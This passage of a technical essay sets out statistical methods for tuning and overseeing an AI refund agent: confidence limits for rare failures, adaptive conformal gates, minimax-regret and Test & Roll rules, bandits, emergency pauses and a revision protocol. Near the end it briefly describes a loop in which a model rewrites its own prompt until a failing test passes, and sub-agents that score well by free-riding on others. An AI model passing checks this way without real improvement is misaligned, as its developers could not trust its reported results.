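*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the conditions for drawing firm conclusions from such data. Every kind of case must have a real chance of being observed, so weighting can't correct the data from a gate that blocked everything below its cut-off. That chance must also depend only on recorded facts. If staff give the agent whichever blocked cases look easy, the results will overstate its performance. Having software select cases at random and log the probability of selection meets both conditions.

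Letting an agent act to find out whether a gate is too strict is suitable only where a mistake does little harm and can be reversed. The shop can afford an occasional wrong refund of $80, but it shouldn't test a gate by letting an agent delete customer records. For actions like that, a person can judge the agent's proposal before the agent acts.

### Failures too rare to count

A gate often exists to prevent a severe failure that hardly ever happens, and a short record gives very little information about such failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outcomes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

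p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For 20 outcomes without a failure, the exact limit is 14%, so an agent that fails severely on one request in seven could still have a clean week. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean outcomes, or 15 weeks, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000, or almost three years.

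*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that 95% isn't always the right confidence level. After 20 clean outcomes, the upper limit on the rate of bad outcomes is 11% at 90% confidence and 21% at 99%. If clustering means that the 20 outcomes carry only as much information as eight independent ones, the 95% limit rises to 31%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, and for how long. A month without known fraud is weak evidence if fraud takes a month to discover.

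A quiet period is therefore a poor reason to raise the shop's limit, especially since a clean record on refunds under $100 isn't evidence about larger ones. The shop can instead base the limit on how much it can afford to lose. With 20 automatic refunds a week of at most $100 each, it can lose no more than $2,000 a week, whatever the failure rate.

One severe failure is also weak evidence of how often such failures happen. After one failure in 20 outcomes, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.1% to 25%. A developer may still have good reason to change the gate immediately because of the damage another failure could do.

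### Moving a threshold after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference is a method that does move a setting after every outcome, and it has a mathematical guarantee. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of possible answers meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and αₜ the current setting, where a lower value produces a wider set. After each outcome, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and the setting becomes

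αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005. A miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The setting stops drifting only when misses occur 10% of the time.

After T outcomes, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even under severe drift. If the setting falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses. The setting therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its net change is γ times the gap between the expected and actual number of misses, so that gap is also bounded.

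In tests on stock-market volatility, a fixed setting's miss rate moved far from 10%, for example during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive setting's miss rate stayed within the range expected from chance. The four stocks featured were chosen from 12 because the fixed setting failed on them, but the adaptive setting worked well on all 12.

The method takes small steps towards a long-run rate, whereas Deming's rule 2 tries to cancel the last error. The same trade-off remains, because larger steps follow drift faster but make the setting less stable. With a step of 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, the average rate is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target after T outcomes, so the shop would need about 3,600 outcomes, or three and a half years, to be sure of being within 5 points. A step of 0.1 guarantees a rate within about 4 points of the target after 240 outcomes, but one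 miss can then move the setting from 10% to 1%.

### Using the rule on a gate

The same rule can control a gate's minimum score. Suppose the shop wants wrong automatic refunds on at most 5% of all requests, and uses a step of 0.02. Each wrong refund raises the minimum score by 0.019, and every other request lowers it by 0.001. When the minimum reaches 1, every request goes to staff. If the minimum starts at 0.8, the agent can make at most 22 wrong automatic refunds in 240 requests, however the requests change. The 5% target would allow 12.

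*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) shows that capping the minimum score at the highest possible score, here 1, breaks the guarantee. Suppose the agent gives every request a score of 1 and settles all of the requests it handles incorrectly. With the cap, staff take one request, the minimum falls to 0.999, the agent makes a wrong refund, and the minimum returns to 1. This cycle repeats, so half of all requests go wrong. Without the cap, the wrong refund raises the minimum to 1.018, and staff take the next 19 requests before the agent handles another, which makes the error rate exactly 5%.

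The guarantee also requires the shop to learn, before the next request arrives, whether each automatic refund was right. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume the true answer always becomes known.

Skalse and colleagues drop that assumption by sending a random share of cases to an expert and never checking the rest. Each expert answer shows how every possible threshold would have done on that case, and inverse-probability weighting turns these results into an unbiased estimate of each threshold's performance. For 240 requests, the method would send about 16% to the expert. But with ten possible thresholds, its worst-case guarantee allows the success rate to fall 65 percentage points below the target. With a million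 requests, that gap would shrink to 4 points.

Even with complete feedback, adaptive conformal inference controls only the average miss rate over a long period. A method that gave an all-inclusive set nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would miss exactly 10% of the time. Gibbs and Candès also prove results about accuracy at individual moments, but only for a fixed model and a fixed set of reference scores. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls those assumptions "clearly problematic", because a developer should be updating both during drift.

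When applied to a gate, the rule can meet its target by sending nearly everything to staff, even if the score is useless. It also counts a wrong $5 refund and a wrong $5,000 refund as one error each, so the shop would still need a fixed limit on the refund amount.

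## When to change something without a test

Requiring statistical significance slows improvement when outcomes are few. The refund shop handles enough requests for 26 comparisons a year with 20 outcomes per version. Suppose each comparison tests a new revision from the earlier mix, where 20% add 5 points, 20% subtract 5 and the rest do nothing. If the effects are additive, the greedy rule gains about 7 points over the year. Requiring a lead of six successes gains about 1 point, because it rejects nearly all the helpful revisions.

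Most of the revisions the greedy rule adopts don't help, but adopting a useless revision doesn't reduce the shop's number of correct refunds. If a change is free, easy to undo, and as likely to help as to harm, the best choice is whichever version has done better so far, however short the record.

### Judging a rule by what its mistakes cost

Statistical decision theory weighs each mistake by the performance it loses. A rule's regret is the chance that it picks the worse version, multiplied by the difference between the two true success rates. Choosing between identical versions therefore causes no regret. Since nobody knows the true rates, the minimax-regret criterion selects the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

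Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that doctors should choose treatments this way instead of by hypothesis tests. Manski recommends the empirical success rule, which picks the treatment with the better average result and nearly minimizes maximum regret in common settings. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) reaches the same rule for companies that are too new to A/B testing to know how well their ideas usually do.

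Suppose the shop's incumbent has a true success rate of 70%, each version gets 20 outcomes, and a coin toss settles ties. The empirical success rule's regret is highest, at about 2.5 points, when the candidate is about 12 points worse than the incumbent and wins 21% of the time. The six-success rule's regret is highest, at about 15 points, when the candidate is about 24 points better and the developer rejects it 62% of the time.

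A significance test makes sense if wrongly adopting a revision is much worse than missing an equally large improvement. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) describes Tetenov's calculation that a one-sided test at the 5% level minimizes the worst-case loss for someone who weighs losses from wrong adoptions about 102 times as heavily as losses from missed improvements. Few developers would weigh them that unequally when revising a paragraph about damaged goods.

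Planning for regret also allows smaller samples. Manski cites a melanoma trial with 1,939 patients, whose investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival. That implies they would tolerate a regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.85 percentage points, and a trial with 488 patients would have met that limit. For the shop, 120 outcomes per version keep the maximum regret to about 1 point, although a significance test on the same data can reliably detect only gains of 15 points or more.

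The rule is simple only when both versions have the same number of outcomes. If a coin toss assigns each request and the groups come out unequal, Stoye's exact minimax-regret rule picks the version where successes exceed failures by more. A candidate with 10 successes and 4 failures beats an incumbent with 5 successes and 1 failure, even though the candidate's success rate is lower. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) finds that minimax regret can recommend a treatment whose estimated effect is negative, and calls such advice difficult to justify after the results are known. Assigning requests in balanced blocks avoids the problem.

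### Test & Roll

How long to test depends on how many requests will benefit from the answer. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, divide a fixed number of future customers into two stages. In the test stage, n customers get each version, so half of them get the worse one. In the roll stage, everyone else gets the version that did better. A longer test makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer customers to benefit from it. The best test size is

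n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)²

Here N is the total number of customers in both stages, s is the standard deviation of a single outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the versions' true success rates.

The shop expects 1,040 requests in the next year. With a success rate near 70%, s² is 0.21. If true rates vary between versions with a standard deviation of 5 points, (s/σ)² is 0.21/0.0025 = 84, and

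n = √(260 × 84 + 63²) − 63 ≈ 98

The test takes about ten weeks. The table compares other lengths, and its last column shows the expected gain over picking a version at random.

| Outcomes per version | Weeks of testing | Chance of picking the worse version | Extra correct decisions in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 39% | 9 |
| 20 | 2 | 36% | 12 |
| 50 | 5 | 29% | 16 |
| 98 | 10 | 24% | 17 |
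| 250 | 25 | 17% | 13 |

A developer who knew the better version from the start would gain 29. Two weeks of testing gains about 70% as much as the best test, even though the developer picks the worse version more than a third of the time. Most of those errors occur when the versions hardly differ. If a new model or another revision is likely to replace both versions after a quarter, N is only 240 and the best test has 32 outcomes per version.

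Feit and Berman estimated σ from 2,101 past website tests. For a page with 100,000 expected visitors, their formula gives a test size of 2,284 people per version, while a conventional calculation gives 18,468. The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time instead of 3.6%, but yields 476 more clicks overall. They assume that deploying a version costs nothing, and advise other methods when the decision maker is risk-averse or a poor choice would cause large losses.

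### What a free change costs

Most changes to a scaffold create work, because someone has to review them and every later editor has to work around them. Over 26 comparisons, the greedy rule adopts about 11 revisions, of which about 8 don't help. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the greedy rule matched the final accuracy of the much stricter REUSE but made four times as many changes.

*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) simulates this trade-off with 70% of variants having no effect. A rule that minimizes expected loss launches the new variant in about half of experiments. That is the best policy if launching a useless variant has no downside. Once the downside exceeds a few percent of a typical real effect, rules that require evidence do better. If a typical effect is 5 points, 3% of it is 0.15 points, or between one and two correct refunds a year at the shop.

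Frequent changes also leave the developer without a long stable period for comparison. With 11 adoptions a year, the scaffold stays the same for about five weeks at a time, which is too short to measure how much the success rate varies from week to week under the same scaffold or to set control chart limits. When the success rate falls, the developer will have several recent edits to suspect.

A short comparison will usually miss a rare harm. Suppose a revision raises the success rate by 2 points, which saves $1.20 per request if a wrong refund costs $60. It also creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5,000 mistake, which costs an average of $5 per request. The revision loses money on average, but there is a 98% chance that 20 outcomes will include no such mistake. Manski criticizes drug trials for a related fault. Trials of the blood thinner warfarin treated stroke as the main outcome and major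 bleeding as a secondary one, although patients care about both. Counting every outcome in money or welfare fixes that fault, but the total still leaves out any harm that hasn't happened yet.

Average regret also ignores how bad an unlucky choice can be, as *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) argues. If the developer penalizes the square of the regret, the best rule splits the traffic. According to the formula in Opocher's review, a candidate that leads by one standard error gets 92% of requests, and a tied candidate gets half. Splitting is rarely possible with government policies but easy with software requests, though the developer then has to maintain two versions.

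Perhaps the most lasting harm is a false belief about what works. A developer who adopts a paragraph after two weeks of lucky results may write five more like it. ZayxShawn found that a greedy loop keeps adopting edits even when no real improvement exists, so a long list of adopted revisions isn't evidence of progress. Anyone who adopts the better-scoring version on little data should record the revision as a guess.

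### How a cost brings back a threshold

A developer can put a price on these costs and work out how large a lead justifies a change. Suppose the effects of revisions average zero with a standard deviation τ, and the measured difference x has a standard error σ. Shrinkage then puts the true effect at Bx, where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²) as before. If adopting a revision costs as much as losing c points of success rate, the developer should adopt it only when

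x > c/B

In the earlier mix of revisions, τ is about 3.2 points, so τ² is 0.001. With 20 outcomes per version, σ² is 0.021 and B is about 0.045. If c is 1 point, the candidate has to lead by 22 points, which takes five more successes than the current version. One point is worth about ten correct refunds a year, or roughly $600, so a change that takes a few hours of a developer's time can require a lead close to the six successes needed for significance. If c is half a point, a lead of three successes is enough. If the change costs nothing, any lead is enough.

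This threshold depends on the stakes, unlike a significance cut-off. With 120 outcomes per version and a 1-point cost, B is 0.22 and the candidate must lead by 4.5 points, which takes six more successes out of 120. A conventional test would require 14 more successes.

Believing that most revisions do nothing shrinks the estimated gain but leaves it positive, so scepticism alone doesn't create a threshold. The threshold returns if the developer believes that revisions do slight harm on average. If the average effect is −1 point and the spread is the same, a free revision needs a lead of 21 points, which is again five successes.

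Requiring a minimum gain also limits how often the scaffold changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers a rule that accepts a revision only if its estimated gain reaches a margin declared in advance, and bounds the chance of accepting a revision whose true gain is smaller than that margin. If every adopted revision really gains at least 5 percentage points, an agent that starts at 70% can adopt at most six before it reaches 100%.

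The developer can also postpone the decision and collect more data. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) works out when this is worthwhile under minimax regret. The more it costs to collect further data, the weaker the evidence needed to act now, and if the cost is prohibitive, the rule becomes the empirical success rule. The usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors is right only if an equally precise second test costs 0.15% of the first test's standard error. For the shop, whose standard error is 14.5 points, that is 0.02 points, or about $14 over a year's requests. Running both versions for two more weeks will usually cost more than that.

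### Faults that one trace can show

The case for some revisions depends on how often something happens, but for others the developer can see the cause directly. Suppose a trace shows the refund agent sending the order number as "#4417" to a tool that accepts only digits, and the tool returning an error. One trace is enough to establish this fault, because the tool will reject every number in that format. The developer can confirm it by calling the tool directly, and can search the logs to count the affected requests.

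It makes no sense to require a statistically significant improvement before repairing such a fault. If the fault spoils 2% of requests, repairing it can raise the success rate by at most 2 points, from 70% to 72%. Detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 8,000 outcomes per version, or more than 15 years of requests.

The trace doesn't show that the repair raises the overall success rate. The agent might have failed those requests anyway for another reason, and the repair might break something else, as the new cost rule did for Microsoft's travel agent. The developer should rerun the failed case and replay a set of stored cases to check whether the repair broke anything else.

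How much a rerun proves depends on what the developer changed. Code that strips the "#" works the same way every time. A missing rule is harder to fix, because adding a sentence to the prompt only makes the intended behaviour more likely and can affect unrelated requests. If the agent would have settled the case correctly half the time without the new sentence, one successful rerun is weak evidence that the sentence helped. Five successful reruns out of five would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

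A plausible explanation of a failure identifies a mechanism only if it makes a definite prediction about later cases. For example, "the tool rejects any order number with a symbol" predicts the result of the next such call, and the developer can check it today. If the explanation is instead "the agent was too sympathetic to this customer", it's unclear what to expect on the next request, so a revision based on it needs evidence of how often the problem occurs, even if a vivid trace prompted the revision.

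### Emergency stops

Waiting for evidence can cost more than a false alarm. Suppose three customers claim refunds for the same order in one morning. This could be a coincidence, or the agent may have a flaw that people are exploiting. Pausing automatic refunds for a day means staff check about four requests, at $6 each. If the flaw is real, leaving them on until tomorrow could cost $1,000.

Manski gives the rule for a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. If treatment always prevents the disease, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness exceeds the loss from treating a healthy patient divided by the loss from leaving the disease untreated. For the shop, this ratio is $24/$1,000, so the developer should pause refunds when the probability of a real flaw is above 2.4%. At exactly 2.4%, there will be about 40 false alarms for every real flaw, and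 the pauses will still break even.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano's method is less suitable here because it assumes that waiting does a fixed amount of harm. In an emergency, waiting does the most harm when the alarm is true.

This reasoning justifies stopping the agent, going back to an earlier version or sending every case to staff, but not rushing out a new prompt whose faults nobody knows. Stopping the agent, like a strict gate, also keeps the developer from seeing how its actions would have turned out, so the developer should set a date for reviewing the stop.

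### Learning while serving

A bandit algorithm avoids a separate test stage by sending more requests to whichever version is doing better. In Thompson sampling, a common form, the software keeps a probability distribution for each version's success rate. For each request, it draws one value from each distribution and uses the version with the higher draw. With the earlier counts of 13 and 16 successes in 20, and all rates equally likely at the start, the candidate has about an 85% chance of getting the next request.

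This flexibility lets a bandit recover from an early mistake. In Feit and Berman's website example, Thompson sampling produced 136 more clicks than Test & Roll, out of nearly 70,000. The advantage grows with the number of versions.

A bandit can gain little on a tiny stream. Over a quarter's 240 refund requests, with true rates varying by 5 points, Test & Roll gains about 2.6 correct decisions over a random choice. Knowing the better version from the first day would gain 6.8. Even an ideal bandit could add only about four more correct decisions than Test & Roll, and a real one would add fewer. That hardly justifies keeping two versions running all quarter.

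Delay makes matters worse. If the shop learns about fraud only after a month, the bandit has to assign the first 80 requests without any settled outcomes. If it used complaints instead, it would favour a candidate that approves doubtful claims. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), which studies bandits for push notifications, also warns against replacing a delayed outcome with a fast proxy.

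Drift can then mislead anyone who compares the versions' averages. Suppose two identical versions succeed 64% of the time in January and 70% in February, with 80 requests each month. The bandit splits January's requests evenly, then happens to send 72 of February's to the candidate. The candidate's expected average over both months is 68% and the incumbent's is 65%, only because a larger share of the candidate's requests came in February.

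Switching between versions may also carry a penalty, for example if both depend on a shared memory that someone has to reset each time. Without a switching penalty, the regret of a good bandit grows with the square root of the number of rounds T. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) proves that with a switching penalty, no method can guarantee regret below the order of T^(2/3) when outcomes may change in any way over time. At these rates, a hundred times as many rounds means about 22 times the regret instead of 10 times. In the hard cases behind the proof, a learner can find out which option is better only by switching between them.

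Bandits are better suited to searching over stored tasks than to live requests, because results arrive at the end of each run and the developer can repeat a task. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) uses them to choose combinations of models for an agent's steps, spending most of the test budget on the promising ones. *BOAD* (2025) uses them to select teams of specialized sub-agents for software tasks. It warns that some sub-agents succeed only by "free-riding" on others, so a team's good score doesn't show which sub-agents contributed to it. On live requests, a bandit is worth considering when the developer has several versions to compare, thousands of requests a week, and outcomes that settle within hours.

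## A written protocol for revising and stopping

The protocol below turns these methods into rules for a small team. It is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. Its numbers suit the refund shop, and other teams will need their own. Each rule comes with a reason, so a team can see what it gives up by changing the rule.

### Sorting revisions

The developer first sorts each revision into one of three classes, because a single standard of evidence would be either too slow for stopping a dangerous agent or too loose for judging a reworded paragraph.

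| Class | What belongs in it | What the developer needs before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Possible harm that grows while the developer investigates | A probability of real harm above the cost of a pause divided by the loss it would prevent |
| Demonstrated fault | A failure whose cause is visible in a trace and predicts what the next such case will do | The fault appears on demand, disappears after the repair, and replayed cases show no new breakage |
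| Performance change | Everything else | A comparison planned in advance |

An emergency justifies restricting the agent but not releasing an untested prompt. The restriction needs a review date because it may keep the team from seeing outcomes that could show the agent was not at fault.

Doubtful cases count as performance changes, because a loose definition of a fault would let most revisions avoid a comparison.

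A replayed case can fail by chance because the agent's results vary between runs. In the earlier example, two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 10% of the 20 saved requests. The developer should therefore rerun each newly failed case five times with each version before blaming the repair. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), similarly advises teams to track pass rates over many runs instead of blocking a change because of one failed run.

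### Planning a performance change

Before the first outcome arrives, the developer writes down six things.

1. The main outcome, who judges it, and which requests don't count. Leaving these choices open can raise the rate of false improvements from 5% to 37%. Barton and colleagues require one definition fixed in advance or a report of every definition tried, because one success among 35 overlapping definitions is what chance would produce.
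2. The smallest gain worth having. Without this figure, the developer can't judge whether a comparison is worth running. The refund shop chooses 5 points, which means about 52 more correct decisions a year, or $3,100 at $60 each.
3. The comparison method. Replays are cheap, so they come first and remove weak candidates. If a revision affects only decisions made from a fixed file, a replay on stored requests that nobody has used for ideas can settle the matter. Otherwise a live comparison decides, because stored customers can't respond to new questions.
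4. The share of the error budget. The shop accepts a 20% chance of making any false adoption in a year, since it can restore an old prompt in a minute. It has time for four comparisons, so each gets 5%.
5. The boundaries for adopting the candidate, giving up on it and withdrawing it for harm. The shop uses the betting test because the developer will look at the results every week.
6. The last day. If the comparison reaches no boundary by then, the incumbent stays and the log records "no verdict" instead of "no gain".

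### Bundling, freezing and rolling back

Small edits with a common aim are bundled into one candidate. If three edits would each add 5 points and their effects add up, testing them together takes about 120 outcomes per version, compared with 1,250 for testing one alone. But a bundle can improve results even if one of its edits is harmful, so bundles exclude edits to payment limits or permissions.

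Nobody edits either version during a comparison. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how overlapping changes can make problems hard to trace. In March and April 2026, the company made three separate changes to its coding agent, each affecting different users at different times. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. One change contained a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning. An unrelated experiment and a display change made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

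Emergency repairs are allowed during the freeze. A repair for a demonstrated fault goes into both versions at once, so neither gains an advantage. If it changes the same part of the scaffold as the candidate does, the comparison restarts with a new share of the budget.

The developer keeps a complete copy of every version, including its memory and settings, because restoring the prompt alone may not restore the old behaviour. One of Barton and colleagues' trading agents took 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its instructions no longer contained, and cited that text three weeks later. After the developer rolls back a candidate, it can return only through a new comparison. Otherwise, it would get repeated chances to pass by luck.

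### After a model update

When the model is updated, the developer treats the agent as new, restarts the control chart, and ends any comparison in progress without a verdict. Otherwise, wins under the old model could push a candidate over the boundary even if it no longer helps under the new one.

The developer then replays stored requests through the current scaffold and through copies that each lack one recent edit. Anthropic used this method to find a harmful line in Claude Code's prompt. The line limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had added it to make a new model less wordy, and it passed several weeks of internal tests. After release, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop for both the new model and its predecessor, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it. Anthropic now tests every change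 to this prompt on each model separately.

When a provider doesn't offer a fixed model version, Jarmak advises recording the dates of an evaluation and treating later reruns as possibly affected by a change in the model.

### When to end tuning

The shop stops running live comparisons when the largest plausible gain from its remaining ideas is too small to detect within half the time the result would stay useful. The other half leaves time to benefit from the result. If the shop expects to keep a model for six months, it can spend 13 weeks on a comparison. That gives it 130 outcomes per version, enough to detect a gain of about 14 percentage points from a starting rate of 70% with a single test at the end.

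Monitoring and fault repairs continue after tuning stops. A model update, a control-chart alarm or a new kind of request is a reason to resume tuning, because each may mean there is now a problem large enough to detect.

### The log

Every revision gets an entry, including untested drafts. Without the abandoned drafts, a later reader can't tell how many chances the developer had to find a revision that did well by luck. This template shows an entry for a bundle of refund edits.

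| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number, week and class | 5, week 3, performance change |
| What changes | Three edits on damaged, missing and late goods |
| Why it should help | 13 of the last 18 failures involved such requests |
| Drafts written | Four: one replayed, three abandoned |
| Versions | Exact model version; scaffold 14 against scaffold 13 |
| Main outcome | Customer receives exactly what the policy allows; staff judge without knowing the version |
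| Smallest gain worth having | 5 points |
| Replay screen | Net gain of at least 5 on 100 stored requests |
| Live comparison | Random pairs in weeks 4 to 12, at most 90 pairs |
| Adopt | Wealth reaches 20, betting 0.4 of it each time |
| Give up | Candidate has no lead after 50 pairs |
| Withdraw for harm | A second account, betting half its wealth on the incumbent, reaches 5 |
| Error budget | 5% out of 20% for the year |
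| Result | Adopted in week 10 after 62 pairs |
| Performance afterwards | 45 of 56 correct |
| Next review | 30 days after adoption, to look for late fraud |

The developer completes everything above "Result" before the live comparison starts. An abandoned draft needs only the first five fields and the reason for dropping it.

### Twelve weeks at the refund shop

Suppose the shop starts a quarter with a true success rate of 70% and receives 240 requests over the next 12 weeks. The results below are invented but typical of a quarter in which the developer has one very good idea.

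In week 1, a customer reports receiving two refunds for the same order. If the agent is paying everyone twice, the shop will lose about $240 a day. A day's pause costs $24 in staff checks, so the developer should pause automatic refunds if the probability of a real flaw is above 24/240, or 10%. The developer estimates the probability at about one in three and pauses automatic refunds for two days. The developer then finds in the payment records that a member of staff had also paid the customer by hand. The alarm was false, and the pause cost $48. The agent kept drafting decisions for staff to approve during the pause, so the week still produced 20 outcomes.

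In week 2, the developer finds the order-number fault described earlier, which affected 5 of the last 250 requests. The tool rejects all ten test numbers containing "#", then accepts them all after a repair that strips the symbol. In a replay of 100 stored requests, six that had failed now succeed, and four that had succeeded now fail. The developer reruns those four requests five times with each version, and each one sometimes succeeds with both versions, so the new failures look like ordinary variation. The developer deploys the repair that day without a live comparison.

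By the end of week 3, the agent has settled 42 of 60 requests correctly, and the developer has read the 18 failures. The developer considers making the agent restate the refund policy before each decision. With this change, the agent gets seven of the 100 stored requests right that the incumbent gets wrong, but gets six wrong that the incumbent gets right. The net gain of one is below the required five, so the developer rejects the change.

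The other candidate is the bundle in the log. It clarifies the rules for damaged, missing and late goods, and instructs the agent to ask for a photograph of any damage. In the replay, it corrects 15 of the incumbent's errors and introduces six new ones, a net gain of nine requests. This is enough to justify a live comparison. The final decision has to rest on that comparison because a replay can't show whether customers will send photographs.

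The screen can be loose because the live test limits false adoptions by itself. If two identical versions disagree on 10% of requests, about 8% of useless candidates will pass the screen. A candidate with a true 10-point gain that disagrees with the incumbent on 20% of requests will pass about 90% of the time.

From week 4, each version handles 10 requests a week. When the two outcomes in a pair differ, the developer's wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if the candidate wins and by 0.6 if the incumbent wins.

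| Week | Candidate wins | Incumbent wins | Wealth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 16.9 |
| 10, after two pairs | 1 | 0 | 23.7 |

At the 50-pair check after week 8, the candidate leads by 13 wins to 5, so the comparison continues. Wealth in the second account, which bets on the incumbent, stays well below 5 throughout. In week 10, wealth in the first account passes 20, and the developer adopts the bundle.

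By then the candidate has settled 54 of 62 requests correctly and the incumbent 42 of 62, an apparent gain of 19 points. Some of that gain is probably luck, which also helped end the comparison early. On the quarter's remaining 56 requests, the candidate gets 45 right (80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 68% to 89%). The developer logs this later result as the better guide to future performance.

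The developer then applies the stopping rule. If the true rate is now 80%, another 13-week comparison could detect only a gain of about 12 points or more. A revision would have to remove more than half of the remaining failures to achieve that, and no idea on the list looks capable of it. The shop therefore stops running live comparisons until something changes.

### What the greedy rule would have done

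A developer following the greedy rule would have adopted the bundle after week 5, when it led by five wins to three. If its true gain was 15 points, waiting until week 10 meant about six more wrong decisions, which cost about $380. But with 20 outcomes per version, the greedy rule would adopt a useless bundle 43% of the time, while the betting test would do so at most 5% of the time.

Over the 12 weeks, a greedy developer could run six comparisons of 20 outcomes per version. With the earlier mix of revisions, the developer would adopt 2.6 of the six on average. About 1.9 of those wouldn't help, and the chance of at least one false adoption would be about 90%. The true success rate would still rise by about 1.6 points on average.

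### How published protocols compare

No accepted standard covers this kind of tuning. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results. OpenAI acknowledges that no definitive processes exist yet for tests built around one organization's work.

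*A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) is an older example from finance. Its checklist has seven headings: the motivation for the research, multiple testing, the choice of data, cross-validation, changes over time, complexity and research culture. The paper illustrates the need for a protocol with a strategy that bought stocks whose ticker symbols had S as the third letter and bet against those with U. The strategy earned nearly 6% a year after adjusting for risk, doing well from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015. The letters have no bearing on returns, but a search through thousands of letter combinations will find some that do well in both periods.

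Arnott and colleagues want researchers to give a reason for a strategy before testing it, since people can invent a reason for almost any result afterwards. The same rule applies to the refund log. Arnott and colleagues also want a record of every model tried, and they warn that a test on held-back data stops being independent once a researcher changes the model to pass it.

Their advice on live systems is stricter. They tell researchers not to adjust a trading model that disappoints in live use, because fitting it to recent results usually makes the overfitting worse. The refund protocol permits revisions because each one has to pass a test on requests that arrive later. A trader who gets one new return a month would wait far longer for that test.

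Guidance from AI laboratories focuses more on building good test sets. Anthropic recommends keeping a regression suite, a set of tasks the agent should nearly always pass, separate from harder tasks that measure progress. It also recommends including cases where the agent should not act, because an agent tested only on whether it searches when it should may end up searching all the time. The shop's stored requests should likewise include claims the agent ought to refuse. For live A/B tests, Anthropic advises waiting for "sufficient traffic" but gives no figure, so a shop with 20 requests a week can't use this advice to decide how long to wait.

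Mullen and Gunderman favour small tests of specific behaviour, such as whether an agent checks its work before finishing, and these suit demonstrated faults well. They also suggest letting a model rewrite its own prompt until a failing test passes, while other tests guard against damage. That loop needs a repeated check at the end, because a single pass can be luck. If the agent passes the test 30% of the time without any real improvement, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five useless edits will pass.

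In the tax project that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, the coding agent works on a problem only after it recurs. That is sensible with thousands of returns, where problems have many chances to recur. Under the refund protocol, a single trace is enough if the developer can reproduce the fault, because a small shop may wait months to see it again.

Jarmak's protocol for comparing coding agents is the closest match. It also starts by defining the smallest useful gain and allows an inconclusive result. It calls for at least three independent repeats of each configuration, which works for stored tasks but not for live customers.

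Barton and colleagues also require evidence for keeping existing parts of the scaffold. They remove any tool that has no measurable effect on the agent's behaviour within a set period. The refund protocol keeps the current version by default, so old paragraphs that never helped can stay indefinitely. A team with a cluttered prompt could reverse the default for its oldest edits and remove those that make no difference in replays.

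### What the protocol costs

The protocol misses most small gains. With the incumbent at 70% and a limit of 90 pairs, the betting test would adopt a candidate with a true gain of 15 points about 60% of the time. The figure falls to about 30% for a 10-point gain and 11% for a 5-point gain. The replay screen lowers these chances, so a bundle that adds 10 points has about a 25% chance of passing both stages.

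If the shop had only the 5-point revisions from the earlier mix to try, one live comparison a quarter would raise its success rate by about 0.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 under the greedy rule. A team can therefore keep the greedy rule for harmless edits that are easy to undo. The full protocol makes more sense for changes that add lasting complexity or could do rare but serious harm, and for teams that need to know whether a revision worked.

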